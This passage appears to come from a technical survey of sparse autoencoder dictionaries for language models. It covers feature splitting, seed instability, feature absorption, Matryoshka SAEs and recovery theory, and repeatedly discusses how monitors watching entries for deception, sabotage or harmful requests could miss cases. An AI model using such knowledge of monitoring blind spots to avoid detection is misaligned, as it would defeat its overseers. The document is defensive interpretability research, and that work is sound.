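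### What splitting does to a coverage count

Suppose that a dictionary divides San Francisco among $m$ entries, that each fires on an equal share of the mentions, and that none fires on anything else. Each entry then has a precision of 1 and a recall of $1/m$, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2\cdot\frac{1}{m}}{1+\frac{1}{m}} = \frac{2}{m+1}.$$

The score is 1 with one entry, 0.67 with two, and 0.17 with eleven. A survey with "San Francisco" on its list would record a clean entry at 1 million and none at 34 million, although the eleven entries together fire on every mention of the city. If the list had the eleven parts instead, the survey would find none of them covered at 1 million and all of them covered at 34 million.

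Real splits are less tidy than this, because a general entry can survive next to the narrower ones, though feature absorption sometimes stops it from activating on cases it should cover. The arithmetic still shows why a monitoring team can't assume that a wider dictionary is safer. Suppose a team watches one entry for requests to help with a crime. If it switches to a wider dictionary, that entry might be split into separate ones for fraud, burglary and drug dealing. The team would have to find all of them, and it would get no warning if it missed one.

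### Sorting new entries from refinements

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, to find out how much extra width goes to new information. For each entry in the wider of two dictionaries, they looked for the entry in the narrower one with the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted an entry as new if its best match scored 0.7 or less, and as a refinement otherwise.

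In a comparison of a dictionary of 1,536 entries with one of 768, 657 of the larger dictionary's entries (43%) were classed as new. One of these fires on "make sure". The most similar entry in the smaller dictionary, with a similarity of 0.35, fires on words such as "suggest" and "note". Each entry from the larger dictionary was then copied into the smaller one, one at a time, and the reconstruction error was measured. Copying in missing information should reduce the error, while copying in a near-duplicate makes the dictionary count the same information twice.

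| Entries of the wider dictionary | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| New (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Refinements (879) | 281 | 598 |

Adding all 657 new entries cut the error by almost 10%, so the narrower dictionary was missing information and not just describing it coarsely. The sorting into new entries and refinements is rough, though, since about a third of the refinements also reduced the error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and found that a threshold of 0.4 worked better than 0.7. A new entry also may not be a concept that anyone would put on a list.

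Leask and colleagues also swapped groups of refinements for their counterparts in the narrower dictionary. The swaps almost always lowered L0 but generally made the reconstruction worse, so the main benefit of a refinement seems to be that fewer entries have to fire. In the discussion of their post, Bussmann and Leask described a weekday entry at width 768 that became entries for the individual days at width 49,152. The weekday direction was close to the mean of the directions for the individual days, so a team that knew which entries to average could rebuild the general one.

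Leask and colleagues trained probes that could use only one dictionary entry. They used eight labelled datasets, on subjects such as the sentiment of product reviews and the language of a text. Accuracy did not rise or fall consistently with dictionary width, and the pattern differed between datasets, so a wider dictionary is not reliably better at giving a common concept its own entry. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, found that about 70% of the entries in 4,000-entry dictionaries had matches at every larger width they tried, and that dictionaries trained on different data shared 26–59% of their entries.

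### Entries that combine several concepts

The entry for San Francisco split into parts, but the sparsity penalty can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe any coloured shape by firing two of them, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, needs to fire only one. The penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no additional information. That dictionary has no single entry for "blue", and if the shapes are equally common, the best entry for detecting it has a recall of one third.

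They trained a second SAE on the first one's directions to see whether real entries are combinations of this kind. This "meta-SAE" breaks each entry's direction into a small number of more basic directions. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 entries, the meta-SAE had 2,304 directions, about four of which were active for each entry. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

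The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the original directions. GPT-4o-mini had to identify each of 1,000 entries from five options, using descriptions of the entry's parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the entries of an ordinary dictionary of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that entries in wide dictionaries are often not basic units. But the unexplained 45% could include something specific to each entry. The decomposition would also look much the same if the model gave Einstein his own direction and placed it near the directions for science and Germany because the concepts are related.

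Merging could leave a dictionary with entries for perjury, false advertising and cheating at cards but none for a safety concept they share, lying. If lying contributes a shared component to the directions of all three entries, a meta-SAE might recover it. Leask and colleagues didn't test safety concepts, so this is only a possibility.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

Dictionaries can differ even when researchers make all the same choices, including width. A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. Each SAE had 32,768 entries, and the activations came from one feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, a small open model.

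Entries come in no particular order, so comparing the two dictionaries requires pairing up their entries. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors that determine when each entry fires. An entry counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared 42% of their entries. Another pair, with about 131,000 entries each and trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

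A slightly different threshold would probably give similar results, because most pairs were either very similar or quite dissimilar. Entries without a real counterpart tended to have worse labels, but some had good ones. One such entry fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its firing with a score of 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary fired on single characters inside longer words. When Paulo and Belrose trained seven more dictionaries, on average about 35% of the entries in each dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight.

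The shared fraction fell when Paulo and Belrose widened the dictionaries or let more entries fire at once, and rose with longer training. Both headline figures come from TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest values for each token. SAEs with a sparsity penalty shared a larger fraction of their entries, which probably explains much of the contrast with Leask and colleagues, who found matches for 94% of entries between GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size. Their dictionaries used the penalty and were mostly narrower. They also used a looser matching rule, which compared only decoder directions and let several entries match the same one, but Paulo and Belrose found that matching each entry to its nearest neighbour made little difference to their own result.

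### Which entries recur

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. Comparing two dictionaries shows only whether an entry recurs, but with 96 they could estimate the probability that each entry would reappear under a new seed. This probability averaged about 0.75, but few entries were near the average. Many reappeared in nearly every dictionary, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. When the researchers compared dictionary designs at similar L0, the more stable dictionaries gave worse reconstructions.

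| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Entries found in at least 95% of other dictionaries | Entries found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned firing threshold for each entry) | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

More training reduced the unstable share but did not eliminate it. In the main TopK setting, the share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

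The unstable entries fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The unstable entries also tended to track spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels and 11% of the stable entries' labels. Removing unstable entries did little harm to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to make up for how rarely they fired. These results suggest that the entries a dictionary misses by chance are mostly unimportant. But rare safety concepts barely affect averages over ordinary text, so these averages don't show that such gaps are harmless to a monitor.

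An entry can also be missing from a second dictionary even though that dictionary captures the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable entries of different dictionaries spanned much the same region of activation space, although the individual directions differed. The dictionaries seem to describe this region with different sets of axes, so a concept in it might have a clean entry in one dictionary and be spread over several entries in another.

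The newest replication, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026), used three seeds and the even smaller Pythia 70M. The share of entries with a match in both other dictionaries was 64% at $k=64$, 56% at $k=128$ and only 3% at $k=256$. At $k=256$, only 21% of entries fired often enough to measure, and about 16% of those were stable. Lim and colleagues also checked whether the matches were real at the two lower settings. Matched entries tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates showed almost no correlation.

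The researchers could predict from a single dictionary which of its entries would recur in others. The best single predictor was how close an entry's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Entries in crowded regions recurred more often, contrary to what the researchers had expected. If the same is true of safety concepts, an isolated entry for sabotage is less likely to recur than one of fifty entries about insults.

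Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, held the design fixed and varied the amount of training data instead. They compared each dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens, using the strict matching rule of Paulo and Belrose. For one TopK variant, 2% of entries matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million. Yet probes restricted to a single entry detected the concepts in a standard benchmark about as well at every amount of data. A concept can therefore have a usable entry even when few entries match, so the 30% and 42% figures do not measure how much of a list of concepts a dictionary covers.

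### Attempts at stabler dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that better training can make dictionaries highly consistent. They report a similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries for language models. In synthetic data with known features, the similarity between learned and true features reached 0.97. These figures are averages over matched pairs, so the average can be 0.80 even if many entries lack a good match. For example, if 64% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but more than a third of the entries would fall below the usual threshold of 0.7.

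*Aligned Training* (2026) modifies how the SAE learns and reports more agreement between seeds throughout training for a 65,000-entry dictionary on Gemma 2 2B. An earlier method, the archetypal SAE, ties entries to examples derived from the training data. According to *Aligned Training*, it appeared stable because the dictionaries started with the same initial weights. Shared initialisation is also a concern for Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's widely used public collection of dictionaries. Its makers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in it started from the same seed, so agreement among them is weak evidence that independently trained dictionaries would agree. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) regularises the SAE's weights and measures agreement with Paulo and Belrose's criterion.

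Even perfect agreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds would not show that they are complete, because they could all lack a feature for sabotage.

### A capture-recapture estimate

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how many concepts a type of SAE could learn. Suppose there are $N$ of them, and each dictionary captures $n$ at random. The second dictionary should then contain a fraction $n/N$ of the concepts in the first. If the observed overlap is $s$, then

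$$s \approx \frac{n}{N}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat N = \frac{n}{s}.$$

The numbers from Paulo and Belrose, $n = 32{,}768$ and $s = 0.42$, give an estimate of about 78,000. The estimate for the Llama dictionaries is about 437,000. Under these assumptions, $s$ is also the share of learnable concepts that one dictionary covers.

The results from the nine dictionaries strongly contradict the assumptions. If every concept had an independent 42% chance of capture in each dictionary, $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, of a dictionary's entries would be missing from all eight others, but Paulo and Belrose observed about 35%.

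One reason might be that some concepts are much easier to capture than others. Let concept $i$ have a chance $p_i$ of getting an entry, independently in each dictionary. On average a dictionary has $\sum p_i$ entries, and two dictionaries share $\sum p_i^2$. The estimate then comes out at about

$$\hat N \approx \frac{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)^2}{\sum_i p_i^2} \le N,$$

with equality only if all the chances are the same. Common concepts appear in both dictionaries and inflate the overlap, which makes the total look too small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20,000 common concepts each have a 95% chance and 200,000 rare ones a 5% chance. A dictionary would have about 29,000 entries, two dictionaries would share 64% of them, and the estimate would be about 45,000. The true total is 220,000. Concepts with no chance of capture don't affect the estimate at all, however many there are.

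Junk entries bias the estimate in the other direction, upward. If a fraction $j$ of each dictionary consists of training accidents that never recur, only $(1-j)n$ entries represent real concepts, and the estimate should be $(1-j)^2n/s$. With $j = 0.3$ and the Pythia numbers, the estimate falls from 78,000 to about 38,000, and the coverage of one dictionary rises from 42% to 60%. The estimate is also too high when two dictionaries divide the same concept differently, because their entries fail to match even though both dictionaries contain the information.

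These biases are hard to separate with the data. An entry that appears in only one of nine dictionaries could be a rare concept, which would mean that many more remain to be found, or it could be junk. A sensible label isn't enough to tell which. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the automatic labels could still score well, although few of the entries recurred.

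### Pooling several dictionaries

Seed variation implies that some gaps are a matter of chance, and that training more dictionaries should fill them. If a concept has a chance $p$ of getting a clean entry in one dictionary, the chance that at least one of $m$ dictionaries has it is

$$1-(1-p)^m .$$

Pooling five dictionaries raises the chance that at least one learns a concept to 83% when $p = 0.3$, but only to 5% when $p = 0.01$. Pooling therefore does little for concepts that the SAE almost never learns.

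Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, tested pooling SAE dictionaries on three language models. Averaging the reconstructions of several SAEs amounts to joining their lists of entries, with each activation scaled down. The pooled dictionaries gave better reconstructions than a single SAE with the same total number of entries, and could also detect concepts better. But joining differently seeded dictionaries produces many duplicates. To reduce them, they also tried boosting, in which each new SAE learns to reconstruct only what the previous ones missed.

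Gerasimov and colleagues pruned their pool by removing duplicates and keeping the entries that recurred most often across seeds, then briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was much more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. But this pruning can reduce coverage because it discards entries that few seeds found. A team looking for rare safety concepts should keep those entries until it has tested them.

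The best test would be to take one list of named safety concepts and check each for a clean entry in, say, ten dictionaries. Junk entries would not be a problem because they match nothing on the list, and entries would not need to be matched between dictionaries. If a concept has a clean entry in three of the ten, pooling the dictionaries can fill the gap in the other seven. If none of the ten has one, the chance that a given dictionary would have one is probably below 26% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval), and a cause other than luck, such as the concept's rarity in the SAE's training text, becomes more plausible. The test would also need an equally large pool of untrained dictionaries for comparison.

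They should also include several widths. One reader of the stitching post pointed out that a dictionary of any size divides some concepts too finely and is still too small to contain others. A narrow dictionary might supply the general entry for San Francisco, while a wide one might supply the entries for earthquakes.

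## Experiments on feature absorption

Even when a wide dictionary still has an entry for a general concept, that entry can miss many cases of the concept. This happens through feature absorption, in which a narrower entry represents the general concept's direction in those cases instead. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an entry that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own entry.

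### Why training favours gaps

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy model with four known concepts, each with its own direction, perpendicular to the others. One concept, the parent, appeared in 25% of inputs, and the other three in 5% each. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four entries learned all four perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer concepts, the child, occur only with the parent, just as "short" can't occur without an initial S. The SAE's parent entry then stopped activating whenever the child was present.

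| Concepts present | Share of inputs | Entries that fire without absorption | Entries that fire with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | None | None |
| Parent alone | 20% | Parent | Parent |
| Parent and child | 5% | Parent and child | Child |

The average number of these two entries that fire on an input falls from 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

The reconstruction stays perfect because the child entry supplies both directions. Let $\mathbf{a}$ be the parent's direction, $\mathbf{c}$ the child's, and $\delta$ the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The parent entry responds to $\mathbf{a}-\delta\mathbf{c}$, and the child entry adds $\mathbf{c}+\delta\mathbf{a}$ to the reconstruction. When both concepts are present, the parent entry fires with strength $1-\delta$ and the child entry with strength 1, so the reconstruction is

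$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{a} + (\mathbf{c}+\delta\mathbf{a}) = \mathbf{a}+\mathbf{c},$$

which is correct for any $\delta$. The reconstruction error therefore does nothing to discourage absorption, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. If the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of the entry's direction, as in the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, its average value is

$$0.20 + 0.05\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\,\right].$$

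This falls steadily from 0.30 at $\delta=0$ to about 0.27 at $\delta=1$. The proof in *A is for Absorption* leaves out the lengths, which makes the final value 0.25.

With full absorption, the parent entry fires on 20% of inputs although its concept is present in 25%, so its recall is 80%. Its precision is still 100%. More generally, if children with their own entries make up a share $s$ of the parent's cases, and all of them absorb the parent's direction, the parent entry's recall falls to $1-s$. If they make up all of its cases, the parent entry never fires, and the concept has split completely.

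Absorption doesn't require a penalty term. Chanin and colleagues also found it with BatchTopK, a design that fixes the average number of entries that fire per input. If the parent entry doesn't fire, another can fire in its place, which improves the reconstruction.

The parent entry may also weaken without going silent. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary between inputs, the trained SAE behaved as follows:

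| Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent entry's activation | Child entry's activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

A child entry alone can't represent a parent whose strength varies, so the parent entry fires weakly as a correction. Partial absorption also appeared when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, and the parent entry's activation was then 0.67 when both concepts were present.

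Some later work uses "absorption" for the opposite case, where the parent keeps its entry and the children lose theirs. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) models $k$ children that are active at once, each consisting of the parent's direction plus its own component of length $\alpha$. If every firing entry adds a penalty of $\lambda$, a single parent entry gives a total loss no higher than $k$ child entries when $\lambda(k-1)\ge\alpha^2 k$. This condition never holds with one active child, so the result doesn't conflict with the toy model above.

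### The word "short"

Identifying a word's first letter is a convenient test for a real model because anyone can check the labels. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at that word. For each letter, they then picked the entry in each Gemma Scope dictionary whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe.

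No dictionary's entries matched the probes' average F1 score. The entries tended to have high precision and low recall at low L0, and the reverse at high L0. The best L0 also differed between letters, with rare letters such as Z doing best at the lowest L0, so tuning L0 for one concept may make the entry for another worse.

In a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000 entries with an L0 of 59, entry 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can name its first letter. Entry 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT". Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of entry 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

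To find out whether the model uses this component, the researchers set entries to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Setting entry 1085 to zero had a far larger effect than doing so for any other entry. When they subtracted the probe's direction from entry 1085 and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model was relying on the entry's "starts with S" component rather than on anything else the entry represents about the word.

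Gaps like this may also make steering unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change which letter the model named as a word's first by zeroing the dictionary entry for the true letter and activating the entry for another. The edits worked completely for some words and not at all for others, and they worked better with dictionaries of 16,000 entries than with 65,000. Absorption would produce both results, although the experiment did not isolate it as the cause.

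### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first had to distinguish it from ordinary splitting, because a letter can have more than one main entry. In one layer 0 dictionary, for example, "starts with L" has one entry for the capital letter and another for the lowercase one. Neither entry has an unexplained gap, and a person who sees both can easily tell what they do.

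A k-sparse probe can distinguish feature splitting from absorption. The researchers raised $k$ one step at a time and counted the added entry as part of a split if the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the score rose by about 0.08 between $k=1$ and $k=2$, and by less than 0.01 at each later step. An absorbing entry usually covers a single word, so adding it hardly changes the score. For example, if the main entry has perfect precision and 80% recall, and one absorbed word accounts for 1% of the letter's cases, adding that word's entry raises F1 from 0.889 to 0.895.

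The test therefore separates large sub-cases from small ones. In the toy model, the child makes up a fifth of the parent's cases, so adding the child entry would raise F1 from 0.89 to 1. By the 0.03 rule, that would count as a split even though the parent's direction has been absorbed. For a safety concept with a few common sub-cases, this rule could hide much of the absorption.

With the main entries identified, the procedure for each letter is:

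1. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main entry is silent. If there are more than 200, draw a random sample of 200.
2. For each word, estimate the effect of removing each active entry on the model's answer.
3. Count the word as absorbed if the entry with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.

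The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, and judged that nearby values would work about as well. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope dictionaries and a few that they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. The absorption rate varied widely between letters, with no obvious pattern. It fell as L0 increased and rose with dictionary width, so absorption may explain part of the drop in sensitivity that Tian and colleagues found in wider dictionaries.

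The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because it counts only cases where the main entries are completely inactive and a single other entry dominates. It misses cases where parent entries fire weakly or where several entries share the parent's direction. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, because by then the model has copied the first letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it will give its answer. Removing an entry at the word's position no longer changes the answer, so the measured rate would be zero no matter how much absorption there was.

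Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, revised the measure to avoid these problems. SAEBench is a suite of eight tests of SAE quality, covering reconstruction, interpretability, concept detection and how well entries keep separate concepts apart. Its absorption score replaces the removal test with a measurement of how much of the probe's direction $\mathbf{p}$ each entry supplies. If $M$ is the total from the main entries and $A$ the total from the absorbing ones, the score for a word is

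$$\frac{A}{A+M}, \qquad A = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{absorbing}} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}, \qquad M = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{main}} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}.$$

A word scores zero if the main entries supply all of the direction found in the activation. The final score is the average over all words that the probe classifies correctly.

The two measures differ in the second row of the toy table. The parent entry supplies 0.22 of the parent's direction and the child entry must supply the other 0.78, so the SAEBench score is 0.78. The original procedure would record no absorption, because the parent entry still fires.

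The new score works at every layer, but it can be too high. In the published settings, it counts any entry outside the main group as absorbing if that entry adds even slightly to the probe's direction. Directions in superposition overlap a little by chance, so unrelated entries could be counted. The score also no longer provides evidence that the model uses the absorbed component. It is therefore better for comparing dictionaries than for measuring what share of a concept's cases an entry misses.

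Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. As width grew from 4,000 to 65,000 entries, absorption worsened in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. A higher L0 reduced absorption and improved reconstruction but often made entries harder to interpret. The researchers suggest an L0 of 50–150 as a compromise between the tests.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is a set of dictionaries inside one another. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 entries on Gemma 2 2B. Its first 2,048 entries must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. The loss adds up the errors of all five reconstructions:

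$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \left\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{m}\right\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ uses only the first $m$ entries. (There is also a small auxiliary term.)

The toy model shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the parent entry but not the child entry. When both concepts are present and the parent entry fires, this dictionary misses only $\mathbf{c}$, for a squared error of 1. If the parent entry does not fire, the dictionary misses both directions and the error is 2. Since both concepts are present in 5% of inputs, absorption adds 0.05 to the average loss. Even if training applies the sparsity penalty at both sizes, absorption reduces the penalty by only about $0.08\lambda$, so it no longer lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ is large.

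At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same width. The Matryoshka SAE also needed, on average, one entry per first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

Bussmann and colleagues found a similar difference for female words, a concept that has more to do with meaning, in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 entries had a general entry for these words, which included "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000 entries, the two names had their own entries and the general one no longer fired on them. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 entries also had specific entries for both names, but its general entry still fired on them. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the effect.

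The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations at an L0 of 40, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Bussmann and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy minor, and at higher L0 the reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions about as little as those of other designs. *Feature Hedging* (2025) finds that the small inner dictionaries are also more prone to hedging, in which an entry mixes in parts of related concepts that the dictionary is too small to include.

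Nesting may not protect rare concepts either. The smallest dictionary has to minimise the error with only 2,048 entries, which favours common and widely useful concepts. A general entry for sabotage might first appear among the last 35,000 entries, along with those for particular kinds of sabotage. Those entries are trained only on the full reconstruction, so training would favour absorption between them just as it does in an ordinary SAE. The published results don't test this because they concern first letters, which are common.

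Matryoshka SAEs also did well on two SAEBench tests of how well a dictionary isolates concepts, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, but that evidence is now much weaker. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that in some settings both scores fell as an SAE trained, which would imply that training makes the SAE worse. He recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs. He left the absorption score out of his audit, reasoning that it diagnoses one specific failure and doesn't measure general quality.

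### Later remedies and their costs

Other methods are meant to reduce absorption without nesting. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. It pairs each entry with the entry whose direction is most similar, and for each of the two it takes the square root of the sum of squared activations over the batch. The penalty is the sum of the two roots, weighted by how similar the directions are.

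In the toy model, dividing by the square root of the batch size gives

$$\sqrt{0.25}+\sqrt{0.05}\approx 0.72 \quad\text{without absorption,}\qquad \sqrt{0.20}+\sqrt{0.05\times 2}\approx 0.76 \quad\text{with it.}$$

The factor of 2 appears because the child entry must fire with strength $\sqrt{2}$ to supply both concepts if its direction has length 1. Absorption lowers the ordinary sparsity penalty but raises this one. The weighting increases the difference because absorption also makes the two directions more similar.

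On Gemma 2 2B, this method reduced absorption without worsening reconstruction, compared with BatchTopK and OrtSAE, an earlier design that directly penalises similar directions. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption, but they were the only design tested whose reconstructions noticeably disturbed the model's predictions. The advantage held when Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with five random seeds at an L0 of 100.

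Their mathematical guarantee depends on a condition that held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked. A stronger penalty reduced absorption further but began to worsen reconstruction. They also warn that the method may suppress distinct concepts whose directions are moderately similar, which could affect related safety concepts such as flattery and manipulation.

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, repeatedly retrained a Matryoshka SAE and kept the entries that mattered most for predicting the next token. After seven rounds, each requiring a full training run, they had a core of 197 entries. New SAEs built around this core had better absorption scores than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, but the interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest L0.

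The core is also unlikely to include rare safety concepts. Each candidate's score is a high percentile of its influence across sampled tokens, such as the 99th. At the 99th percentile, an entry that fires on fewer than 1% of tokens scores zero, however important it is when it fires.

Two other designs have less supporting evidence. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that its design tends to have lower absorption scores than TopK at a width of about 16,000, with a similar amount of splitting. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose entries one at a time to explain what remains of the activation, can recover hierarchies in toy data. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs can improve reconstruction by exploiting superposition noise, without learning the true features.

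Absorption can also be partial, which a yes-or-no count misses. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested several SAE designs on images, including some built to learn hierarchies, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They looked for parent entries that switch off and for "soft" absorption, in which the parent entry weakens as the child entry grows stronger. Both forms interfered with the hierarchies. A monitor that raises an alarm only above some activation level could miss softly absorbed cases even though the parent entry is firing.

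### General safety concepts

Deception, harmful requests and sabotage are general concepts with many specific forms, so absorption could affect them badly. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for harmful requests and separate entries for fraud, hacking and drug dealing, which together make up 70% of harmful requests. If all three fully absorb the general direction, the general entry's recall is 30%. If the frequency pattern from the Claude dictionaries holds, common kinds of request are also the most likely to get their own entries, so the general entry would miss the most common requests and fire on unusual ones.

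Monitoring the specific entries as well would fill the gaps, but *Tree SAE* (2026) reports that earlier hierarchical SAEs do not indicate which entries are parents and which are children, and that pairing entries with similar directions does not reliably recover the relationship.

Absorption may affect safety concepts less than first letters, because the child concept does not always imply the parent. The word "short" always starts with S, but a passage about an offshore account only sometimes involves deception. In the toy model, a 5% chance of the child occurring without the parent was enough to keep the parent entry firing at two-thirds of its normal strength. However, some children of safety concepts do always imply the parent, such as a false invoice, which always involves deception.

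Chanin and colleagues mention deceptive behaviour as a case where absorption would be worrying, but they measured it only for first letters. The SAEBench score and the comparisons of remedies that rely on it also use first letters. None of these studies measures absorption on a safety concept, so the scores of 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs don't measure the share of lies or harmful requests that an entry would miss.

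The SAEBench procedure could be adapted fairly directly to a safety-relevant concept such as harmful requests. A team would train a probe for the concept, find its main entries, and collect the requests that the probe detects but those entries miss. It would then check which other entries supply the probe's direction, and report the main entries' recall separately for each kind of request, such as fraud or hacking. The team should leave entries for large sub-cases out of the main group, since the 0.03 rule would otherwise classify them as splits.

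It is harder to tell whether there was a general concept to absorb. Smith and colleagues suggested that a probe for harmful intent may combine many smaller concepts. The specific entries would then line up with the probe without having absorbed anything. For "short", removing the probe's direction from entry 1085 showed that the model used that component to name the letter. A similar test for harmful requests could remove the shared direction from the fraud entry and check whether the model refuses less often. If refusals didn't change, the entry's similarity to the probe would be weak evidence of absorption.

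## Theory of which concepts a dictionary of a given size recovers

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption in hundreds of dictionaries and concluded that varying the width or sparsity is not enough to eliminate it. Peng and colleagues have since proposed a more hopeful mathematical theory, which predicts that a dictionary will have entries for both general concepts and their special cases if it is wide enough and fires enough entries at once. A rival theory predicts that extra entries may go to a few common concepts while rarer ones get none. The disagreement matters for safety because it concerns which concepts a wider dictionary would add.

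### The recovery principle

Peng and colleagues assume a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each activation is exactly a weighted sum of concept directions and at most $K$ of the model's $M$ basic concepts are active in any input. They also assume that the directions differ enough that two different sets of $K$ concepts never produce nearly the same activation. If the inputs combine the concepts in enough ways, the list of concepts is then essentially unique, in that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly needs at least $2K$ active entries on some inputs.

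Real dictionaries are too small to hold every concept, and they rebuild activations only approximately. The recovery principle is a theorem about dictionaries of this kind. Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of concept $i$, meaning the share of inputs in which it is active, and number the concepts from the most common to the least. A dictionary with $m$ entries has room for $m$ concepts. The combined prevalence of all the others is the tail mass,

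$$T(m) = p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M .$$

Suppose the dictionary fires at most $K$ entries at once and its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It then recovers every concept for which

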